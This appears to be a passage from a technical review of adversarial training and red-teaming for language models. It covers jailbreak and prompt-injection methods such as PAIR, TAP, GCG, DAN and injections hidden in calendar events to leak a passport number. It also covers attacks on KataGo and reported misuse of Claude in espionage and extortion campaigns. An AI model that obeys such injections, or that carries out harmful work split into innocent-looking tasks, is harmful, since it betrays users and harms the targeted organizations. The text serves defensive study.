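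The study found that Best-of-N attacks, which make thousands of attempts, benefited especially from false positives. It suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. With a precision of 50%, a reported rate of 80% would become 40%. This corrects the average but does not identify which of a defender's training examples were wrong.

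### The cost of a jailbreak to the attacker

Even a reply that fully complies may be wrong. It is hard to check instructions for a weapon, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were correct. They define the jailbreak tax as

$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}},$$

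where "before" refers to the model without the added refusals and "after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Jailbreaking it with PAIR cut its accuracy to about 8%, a relative loss, or tax, of about 91%. Giving the model a long series of example answers to forbidden questions barely reduced its accuracy. Fine-tuning away the refusals also preserved most of its accuracy, which shows that the model had not lost the ability to solve the problems.

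Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and larger models did not lose less accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues also found this loss when they tested attacks against Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which made the model refuse most of them. The PAIR and TAP attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

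Mathematical tasks may exaggerate the problem for some kinds of misuse, because one wrong step ruins a calculation, whereas a phishing email can contain mistakes and still work. Even so, if a training game rewards any non-refusal, much of the training could go toward attacks that a real attacker would abandon after reading the model's output.

### Guarding targets when the attacker's aims are uncertain

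Researchers in physical security have studied mistaken beliefs about an attacker's goals in more detail. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker observes these probabilities before choosing a target. A developer is in a similar position when it releases a model.

Suppose there is one guard and two targets. The defender loses 10 if someone attacks A while it is unguarded and 5 if someone attacks B while it is unguarded. An attack on a guarded target costs it nothing. If the defender guards A with probability $p$ and B the rest of the time, its expected losses are

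$$L_A=10(1-p),\qquad L_B=5p.$$

Setting the two equal gives $p=2/3$. The defender then loses 3.33 on average, whichever target the attacker prefers.

Now suppose the defender believes that the attacker values A at only 1 and B at 5. The attacker expects to gain $1-p$ from A and $5p$ from B, so it will choose B if $p$ is at least 1/6, assuming it breaks ties in the defender's favor. To lure the attacker to B while guarding B as much as possible, the defender guards A one sixth of the time and expects to lose 5/6, or 0.83.

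If the attacker actually values A at 10, it expects 8.33 from A and 0.83 from B, so it attacks A and the defender loses 8.33. The misspecification gap is 7.5. The regret is 5, because guarding A two thirds of the time would have limited the loss to 3.33.

Caution can also increase the defender's loss. If the attacker really does value A at 1, a defender who guards A two thirds of the time loses 3.33 when it could have lost 0.83, a regret of 2.5. Relying on the belief is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the attacker values A at 10 is below one third.

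A defender who cannot estimate that chance might instead limit its worst regret. If it guards each target half the time, it loses 2.5 when the attacker values A at 1 and 5 when the attacker values A at 10. Its regret is 1.67 in both cases, lower than the worst regret of either other plan. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (2014) develops this approach for attackers whose values are known only within a range.

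Deciding how many seeds to devote to each kind of harm is similar to allocating a fixed supply of guards, because training examples are limited and more caution about one subject can cause over-refusal. A developer can weight the seeds by the damage each harm would do or by what it thinks attackers want.

### Attackers who choose imperfectly

People do not always pick the target with the highest expected gain, even when their aims are known. The quantal response model assumes that they choose better targets more often, but not always. If target $i$ offers the attacker an expected gain of $u_i$, the probability of an attack on it is

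$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker chooses at random. As $\lambda$ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target.

Under this model, the plan that guards A one sixth of the time is weak even when the defender is right about the attacker's values. The plan gives an attacker who values A at 1 and B at 5 the same expected gain from either target, so half of all attacks hit A, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The defender loses $(8.33+0.83)/2=4.58$ on average.

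With $\lambda=0.76$, the best plan against this attacker is to guard A about 48% of the time, for an average loss of 2.94. If the attacker turns out to value A at 10, the loss under this plan is about 4.9, compared with 8.3 under the original plan. Allowing for imperfect choices can therefore protect a defender who is wrong about the attacker's goals, even though the model was designed for a different error.

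In *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested such plans on 218 volunteers, who played 2,960 games based on the scheduling of security patrols at Los Angeles airport. In each game, the player chose one of eight doors to attack, three of which had guards. The experiment used four sets of payoffs and four conditions, which ranged from seeing nothing of the guards' schedule to knowing it fully.

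They compared six ways of placing the guards. The most successful, COBRA, assumed that players might pick any door whose value was close to the best, and that players who had seen little of the schedule would lean toward thinking every door was equally well guarded. It earned the defender significantly more than the standard method, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker.

In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011) used a similar game with eight gates, three guards and seven sets of payoffs. They estimated $\lambda$ at 0.76 from earlier human choices and calculated the best plan against an attacker who follows quantal response. This plan did better than COBRA and better than plans based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks.

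Researchers then tried to do without a detailed model of the attacker. When the attacker departs from its best choice, MATCH (2012) limits the defender's loss in proportion to what the attacker gives up. MATCH outperformed the quantal response plan. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013) then replaced the expected gain in the quantal response formula with a weighted sum of the probability that the target is guarded, the reward and the penalty, with weights fitted to people's choices. This version beat MATCH in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games.

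The experiments support using data on attackers when it is available. But real attackers choose their own goals, while the researchers told their players what each target was worth and paid them accordingly. The players therefore had little reason to pursue goals the defender didn't expect.

### What real attackers want

Benchmark goals are a poor sample of those aims, partly for good reasons. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that publishing the replies would not create a new danger. A malicious user has more reason to ask for something that is hard to find. Benchmarks can also give some goals too much weight by accident. Of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, 24 are for bomb-making instructions.

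Competitions add goals of their own. Nasr and colleagues, for example, awarded a $200 prize for brevity in each challenge, though few criminals would care how long an injection was.

Developers' threat reports describe longer projects with more ordinary motives. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 covers a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. It also describes North Korean workers who used Claude to obtain and keep remote jobs at American companies. They mostly asked for help with interviews and everyday programming, requests that a judge would correctly label harmless.

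In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, which the attackers broke into tasks that looked innocent on their own and presented as legitimate security testing. A training game that scores one reply at a time would give a simulated attacker little or no reward for such a campaign, because the harm comes from many replies combined.

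OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (October 2025) reports a similar pattern in scams, influence operations and hacking. It found that attackers mostly added AI to their existing methods to work faster, and had not gained new abilities from OpenAI's models.

Some attackers want to copy the model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on its answers. Refusing harmful requests would not stop this kind of attack, because the attacker wants the helpful replies.

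These reports are better evidence of what attackers have tried than of how common each goal is. Companies choose which cases to publish, and they can describe only the people they caught. Someone who runs an open model on private hardware never appears in their records. Prompt injection is also hard to trace because the attacker needs no account with the developer. A developer could reasonably use the reports to add missing goals to its seeds. Removing a serious harm from the seeds because no report mentions it would be riskier, much like leaving target A almost unguarded based on a guess.

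## Knowledge and timing: attackers who adapt to the finished model

In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the defender can respond whenever the attacker finds a weakness, but this exchange ends when the model is released. Real attackers may do better than the simulated attacker, even with the same inputs, search budget and goals, because they move last.

### Exploitability

Developers can test how well a finished defender resists attackers who adapt to it by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it. The new attacker's success rate measures the defender's exploitability. The attacker left over from training provides a weaker test because it learned mostly against earlier versions of the defender, and the defender has learned to resist it.

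Game theorists define exploitability more strictly, as the amount by which the best possible opponent beats the score that perfect play by both sides would produce. In a safety game, a perfect defender never fails, so exploitability is simply the best attacker's success rate. If $F(d,a)$ is again the share of attempts on which defender $d$ fails against attack $a$, and $S$ is the simulated attacker's strategy set, then

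$$F(d,a_{\text{new}})\le\max_{a\in S}F(d,a).$$

The right-hand side is the true exploitability. A newly trained attacker gives only a lower bound on it, because it may not have found the best attack. The attacker left over from the model's training also gives a lower bound, usually a much looser one. A misspecification gap can therefore appear even when the real attacker's strategy set is exactly $S$.

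### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go isolates the effect of timing better than any test with language models. Its rules fix what each player may do, one player's win is the other's loss, and no judge can misread the result.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers froze it and trained an attacker network on games against it. The attacker could not see KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position and used this to predict KataGo's replies. Training started against older versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

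The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, after using 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that blocked the trick, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another attacker against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

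The attacker was bad at Go in general and lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. Finding the attack took about 2,200 GPU-days of computation, but a person could then reuse it with almost none.

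### Defended programs against new attackers

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the updated program, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated versions. Using a slightly different ring attack, it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

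In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in the same way. The first was KataGo's continuing training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker, and a new attacker then learned to beat that defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas, with a transformer.

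The table gives the results for attackers trained against each program. Computing power is the attacker's total, including that of any earlier attacker it was built on, as a share of the program's.

| Program | Attack | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (no defense) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
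| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, next attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, next attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
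| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues put the first attacker's share at 14%, because they had a lower estimate of the computing power behind KataGo.)

The nine-round experiment shows the effect of timing most directly. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The next attacker, which had the same rules, goal and training method as the earlier ones, won 59% of its games. A developer who relied on the earlier attackers would have underestimated the defender's exploitability by more than 50 percentage points.

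A new attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defender. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did fairly badly against the defender it trained on. The final attacker beat those defenders as well, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. One failed attempt to train an attacker is therefore weak evidence that the defender is robust.

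The defenses made attacks harder. The separate attacker did well when the program examined 512 positions per move, but stopped improving at a 4% win rate when it examined 4,096. But the nine rounds seem to have weakened the program's ordinary play. The 2022 version of KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both searched equally.

Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, in ways human players would find trivial. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, which let the attacker revive a group that had seemed lost. The transformer's defeat suggests that convolutional networks did not cause the weakness. The attacker used far more computing power than the transformer did, but only because the transformer's own training was short.

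Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that a later design mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut the ring attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. They used 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the figure measures resistance to an old attack rather than exploitability by an attacker who adapts to the new design.

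The problem may be less severe for chatbots than for Go programs, because a chatbot can always refuse, while a Go program has no move that is safe in every position. But a chatbot has to handle a far larger range of inputs, and it becomes useless if it refuses too often.

### What an adapting attacker adds for language models

Training against an attacker that adapts could make a language model less exploitable, because the defender trains against attacks that respond to its own changes. The table gives the Qwen2.5-7B defender's failure rates in Paulus and colleagues' comparison of AdvGame's learning attacker with one that learned only the output format. It adds results for the role-play jailbreaks in DAN.

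| Attacker in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Learning | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The learning attacker cut the failure rate on DAN by about a third, less than on WildJailbreak but much more than on HarmBench. Usefulness stayed about the same. Paulus and colleagues think the learning attacker helped by making the training prompts more varied and difficult.

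Self-RedTeam's results are uneven too. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with defender-only training, in which the model trains on fixed prompts. Both versions in the table also trained on supervised examples of helpful answers.

| Model | WildJailbreak, defender-only | WildJailbreak, self-play | HarmBench, defender-only | HarmBench, self-play | DAN, defender-only | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
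| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 19.3% | 17.8% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play helped every model on WildJailbreak, the source of the training seeds. It made little difference on HarmBench, and all four models did very slightly worse on DAN. Self-play looked better without the supervised examples. For instance, it cut the 14B model's failure rate on DAN from 12.2% to 4.0%, although Llama's rose from 19.7% to 24.6%.

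Some of the benefit may come from extra training rather than an attacker that adapts. Liu and colleagues note that self-play used 50% more training samples and, without the supervised examples, took 44% to 48% longer. A fairer comparison would give the defender-only model the same number of samples, perhaps written by an attacker that never learns.

Wallace and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they trained GPT-Red at a much larger scale. They compared it with frozen language models prompted to write attacks, including some models that could test their drafts on the defender. Defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker was also learning.

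None of these comparisons measures exploitability, because the test attacks did not come from an attacker trained against the finished defender. The fixed jailbreak sets cannot adapt. PAIR, TAP and GCG, which Paulus and colleagues also used, adapt to a defender within a single request but keep nothing for the next. The attacker from AdvGame's training does not measure exploitability either, because the defender had already trained against it.

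In their work on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a defender that did not learn. These attackers were better mainly against the defender they had trained on, and did worse against others. Tests with a general-purpose attacker may therefore underestimate how often a specialist would succeed. GPT-Red had a low success rate against GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An attacker trained only against the finished GPT-5.6 might succeed more often.

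The tests of SecPO, the defense against prompt injection, came closer to measuring exploitability because one attacker, PISmith, trained separately against each finished defender. But against Llama 3.1 8B with SecPO, PISmith succeeded less often than a genetic search that did no training. The best estimate of exploitability is therefore the highest success rate that any attack achieves, and here too it is only a lower bound.

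### When the attacker knows the design

A real attacker may also know how a defense works. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Users can replace a stolen key far more quickly and cheaply than a whole system. Designs also tend to leak, and developers often publish them.

Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to language models. They assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defense rather than the attacker's ignorance. Some of their attackers know the design but cannot see the weights. These attackers do see the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, much as the Go attackers could see KataGo's evaluations.

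Their attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% of the time with it. That knowledge cut the share of attacks that failed by about four fifths, from 24% to 5%. Keeping the design secret would not have made MELON safe, since most attacks succeeded anyway. But testing it against attackers who didn't know the design would have made it look noticeably safer than it was.

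A simulated attacker in a training game can learn about a defender's design only through the rewards it receives and whatever else the developer shows it. Self-RedTeam's attacker, for example, never sees the defender's private reasoning. Telling the attacker how the defense works would take little effort and would bring training closer to Kerckhoffs's assumption, but the attacker would still be training against an unfinished model.

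Nasr and colleagues also would not count a defense as secure if a cluster of GPUs could break it in 24 hours. The separate attacker in the nine-round Go experiment needed about 1,400 GPU-days, which 1,400 GPUs could supply in one day. Needing that much computing would deter an amateur but not a large company or a government. A developer worried mainly about amateurs could reasonably value such a defense more than Nasr and colleagues do.

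### Cycling and forgetting

Training both players together doesn't guarantee steady progress. They may cycle through the same strategies, as rock-paper-scissors players would if each always chose the move that beat the opponent's last one.

Suppose a defender can guard against role-play or coded language, but not both without refusing too many harmless requests. If it guards against role-play, the attacker switches to coded language. The defender then learns to guard against coded language and stops guarding against role-play, so the attacker switches back. More rounds of training would only repeat this cycle. If the developer stops training just after the defender has adapted, the attacker left over from training never succeeds, but a new attacker who uses the unguarded tactic always does.

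At the equilibrium of this game, the defender guards against each attack half the time, so either attack succeeds 50% of the time. Players can approach the equilibrium by responding to the average of their opponent's past moves instead of only the latest one. But a randomized defense is weak if the attacker can keep trying. If the defender chose afresh for every attempt, an attacker with five attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

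A language model usually doesn't face such a stark choice, since it can learn to recognize both role-play and coded language. It might still cycle if learning to resist one kind of attack made it forget how to resist another. Mixing old attacks into later training would help prevent this.

Tseng and colleagues checked for cycling and forgetting by playing every attacker from the nine rounds against every defender. With enough search, each defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. The attackers could also generally beat all the earlier defenders, even though they no longer trained on data from earlier rounds. Both sides were therefore improving, but the final defender was still highly exploitable because it did not generalize to new versions of the ring.

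The same check would work for language models if developers saved copies of both players during training. Wallace and colleagues did part of it by testing later versions of the attacker against earlier versions of the defender, on a task about which instructions a model should obey. The attacker kept improving, which is evidence that it did not forget, but the test does not show whether the defender did. Self-RedTeam trains on attacks as it generates them and does not deliberately return to old ones, so its defender may be more likely to forget than the one in Go.

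AdvGame's players generate their training text with a moving average of their recent weights instead of the latest weights, which could reduce cycling. Without the averaging, the Qwen defender's failure rate rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak, a much larger effect than fixing the attacker had. Paulus and colleagues suggest that training on text from the latest weights makes the players overfit to recent changes. Averaging can also stabilize training for reasons unrelated to cycling, and it does not always help. In the GRPO version of AdvGame, it raised the HarmBench failure rate from 14.9% to 33.6%.

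The defender cannot respond to attacks that appear after its release unless the developer updates it, however well the two players trained together. Updates can take relatively little computing power once the developer knows about an attack. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But each update produces another fixed model that attackers can adapt to. KataGo's developers added positions from the newest ring and gift attacks in February 2024, and by May another ring attacker could beat the program in 75% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

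## Training against several attackers and testing against held-out ones

Developers cannot test a model against future attackers. The closest substitute is to test it against several attackers not used in training and compare the results with those for the attacker used in training.

### Reading a table of defenders and attackers

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame's defenders and competing ones against four attackers on HarmBench's test set. In the table, rows are defenders, columns are attackers, and values are attack success rates.

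| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

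AdvGame's defenders did best against every attack, except that GCG succeeded slightly less often against Self-RedTeam's Qwen model. That difference is about six of the 320 test requests and could be chance.

Each row shows which attackers one defender is weak against. GCG was the most successful attacker against AdvGame's Qwen model and the least successful against Self-RedTeam's. A developer who tested only with GCG would have thought the two models were about equally safe, although PAIR succeeded five times as often against Self-RedTeam's model as against AdvGame's.

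AdvGame's Qwen model trained against the attacker in the last column, which succeeded 11.3% of the time. The misspecification gap is −4 points if PAIR is treated as the real attacker, −1 if TAP is, and +14 if GCG is. These success rates don't show which attacker is strongest, because the attackers had different budgets. AdvGame's attacker wrote ten prompts per request without seeing any replies, while the other three ran at their default settings.

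A real attacker can also try all four methods. At least one of them would succeed against AdvGame's Qwen model on between 25.3% and 53.8% of requests. The lower figure applies if GCG's successes include all the others, and the higher one if no two methods succeed on the same request. Separate success rates cannot narrow that range, so a test should also report the combined rate, as the MixAT paper does.

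### Whether a filter can replace the missing attacker

Paulus and colleagues deliberately left GCG out of AdvGame's attacker model because they expected a separate perplexity-based filter to catch unreadable strings. They did not test the defender with such a filter. The filter would have to stop 55% of the GCG strings that now succeed to bring GCG's success rate down to 11.3%, the rate of AdvGame's own attacker.

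Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on a similar attack in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They hid injections in a calendar event to make Gemini 2.0 leak the user's passport number. One of their attacks, Beam Search, adds random tokens to the end of a written injection and keeps those that make the leak more likely. They set the filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts.

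The filter stopped almost none of the injections that Beam Search had optimized against the undefended model. They succeeded 98.6% of the time without the filter and 97.8% with it. When the researchers ran the search again with the filter in place, the new injections succeeded 68.0% of the time. An attacker who knows about a filter should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the second search probably got stuck, and 97.8% is the better estimate of the risk.

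Shi and colleagues had expected the filter to help against this attack. It may have failed because the random tokens followed several sentences of ordinary prose, which made the whole text look more normal. GCG strings attached to HarmBench's short requests could be easier to detect, so the filter might still work for AdvGame. Confirming this would require testing it against an attacker who knows about the filter.

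Training seems to have helped more than the filter. Gemini 2.5 was trained on data derived from injections found by Beam Search and two other attacks, and Beam Search never succeeded against it in the calendar scenario. Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways, so the training may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### ImageNet-UA, an early held-out test

Image researchers had a standard test with held-out attackers by 2019. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, which scores a network against six attacks that its developers are asked not to train on. One limits the sum of all pixel changes, and another warps the image. The other four were new. They alter the image's compressed JPEG form or add fog, snow or a striped texture, all optimized to mislead the network.

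A network can look robust simply because a new attack was too weak. Kang and colleagues therefore ran each attack $A$ at six strengths, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$, and compared the network with specialists:

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy achieved by any network trained against that attack. A score of 50 means that Acc is half of ATA. The overall score is the average over the six held-out attacks.

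The table gives results for networks that trained against changes of limited size to each pixel. They classified photographs into 100 classes.

| Limit per pixel in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against the training attack | Score against held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
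| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who looked only at the training attack would choose a limit of 16. The network trained with that limit did worse on the held-out attacks and on unaltered images than the one trained with a limit of 4. Strengthening the simulated attacker helped against every attack up to a point, after which the network adapted to the training attack at the expense of the others.

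Adding a second attacker hardly helped. Training against an attacker with a limit on the total size of its change gave a held-out score of up to 50.7. Training against that attacker and one with a different kind of limit took twice as much computation and reached 50.9. Both attacks make small changes to pixels, so the second may have covered little that the first did not. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacks, raised another network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

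The overall score is an average, so it understates the danger from an attacker who picks the network's weakest point. The six attacks also stop being a held-out test for any developer who trains on them.

### Measuring the gap for a language model

To hold out an attacker properly, a developer has to leave its whole family out of training, not just some of its prompts. Shi and colleagues used different tools, conversations and private data in training and testing, but they generated the injections for both with the same three attack algorithms. They acknowledge that any protection against unknown attacks therefore cannot be quantified.

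Even holding out a tool changed the results. Gemini 2.5's training included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar. The table gives success rates for attacks optimized separately against each model. In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
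| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Against TAP, the new model was much safer with email but barely safer with the calendar. The success of the other two attacks fell at least as much with the calendar as with email, so robustness carried over to the new tool for some attacks but not others.

The attacks being compared should also have matching budgets, as two of the searches in SecPO's tests did. Against Gemini 2.5's email tool, TAP used 2,160 queries to find its best injection and Beam Search used 12,519. TAP still performed better, so the mismatch does not change the conclusion. If Beam Search had performed better, its larger budget might have been the reason.

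At least one attacker should develop attacks from scratch against the finished model, because attacks written for an older model can miss its weaknesses. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing injections optimized against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time against that model but 18% against Gemini 2.5. They found TAP's 94.6% success rate in the calendar scenario only when they attacked Gemini 2.5 directly.

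Attacks written for the undefended model are still worth running against a defended one. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on each of eight defenses for Gemini 2.0, and in 8 of the 24 combinations, the older injections worked better than those optimized against the defense.

Human red teamers can cover families that none of the algorithms attempts, provided that they get time with the finished model.

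The choice of judge matters as much as the choice of attackers. Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Gemini called the function the attacker wanted with the user's private data in it, which a program can check exactly. No such check exists for harmful advice, so a developer should test with a different judge from the one used in training, and people should read a sample of the replies the test judge passed as well as those it flagged.

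### What a run of failures can establish

Suppose 300 independent attempts on a model all fail. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. When every attempt fails, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Tests on HarmBench commonly use forty attempts, and if all forty fail, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

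A 1% success rate is high if attackers can keep trying. To show that an attacker with 800 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, a developer would need to bound the success rate at 0.0064% per attempt, which takes about 47,000 failed attacks in a row.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Red teamers often send variations on a few ideas, which tend to fail together. If attempts come in groups of $m$ and their outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ attempts carry about as much information as

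$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 300 attempts in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to 5%. When every attempt has failed, the results give no way to estimate $\rho$, so the developer has to assume a value.

A larger problem is that the bound applies only to attackers like those who made the attempts. Suppose these attackers really do succeed 1% of the time, but a tenth of real attacks come from an untested family that succeeds 80% of the time. The overall success rate is then $0.9\times1\%+0.1\times80\%=8.9\%$, and it rises once other attackers copy the method.

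With 1,799 independent prompts, the test of old injections on Gemini 2.5 would have a margin of error of about two points around its 18% result. But those injections were written for another model, so ten times as many prompts of that kind would not have brought the result any closer to 94.6%.

### Four ways to train under uncertainty

If a developer can simulate several types of attack but doesn't know which one real attackers will use, it has to decide how to weigh them. Let $L_k(\theta)$ be the loss of a defender with parameters $\theta$ under attack type $k$, and let $L_k^*$ be the lowest loss that any available defender achieves against that type. With $K$ types, three possible objectives are

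$$\min_\theta \frac1K\sum_k L_k(\theta),\qquad \min_\theta\max_k L_k(\theta),\qquad \min_\theta\max_k\big[L_k(\theta)-L_k^*\big].$$

The first minimizes the average loss, the second minimizes the worst loss, and the third minimizes the worst regret. They can lead to different choices, as these invented failure rates show.

| Defender | Attack type 1 | Attack type 2 | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
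|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 56% | 29% | 56% | 16 points |
| B | 30% | 40% | 35% | 40% | 28 points |
| C | 14% | 50% | 32% | 50% | 12 points |

Defender A has the best average, B the best worst case and C the smallest regret. Choosing by average suits a developer who thinks both types are equally common and will stay that way. Choosing by worst case suits one who expects attackers to find whatever works. But B does much worse against type 1 in return for a modest gain against type 2, which beats every defender at least 40% of the time. Minimizing regret avoids giving up so much for an attack that no defender can reliably stop. It requires more training, though, because the developer needs a specialist against each type to learn what is achievable. ImageNet-UA compares networks with specialists for a similar reason.

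The choice of objective does not always change which model is best. Among the three Qwen models in AdvGame's table, the one trained with AdvGame has the best average, the best worst case and the smallest regret (2 points).

The fourth method gives more weight to individual training examples that the defender handles badly, whatever type of attack produced them. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, call their version WARDEN and add it to training methods that attack embeddings. If example $i$ has loss $L_i$, its weight in the next update is

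$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}.$$

All examples count about equally when $\tau$ is large, but the hardest ones get most of the weight when it is small. If three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3, the fourth gets 29% of the weight with $\tau=10$ and 71% with $\tau=1$. WARDEN adjusts $\tau$ during training, within a limit on how unequal the weights can become.

On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6% with no loss of usefulness. GCG's success rate fell from 55% to 27.5%. A moderate limit on the reweighting worked best, probably because a looser one let a few hard examples dominate training. According to the paper, reweighting the attacks in the training data does not guarantee robustness to very different ones. An attack type missing from the data has a weight of zero under all four methods.

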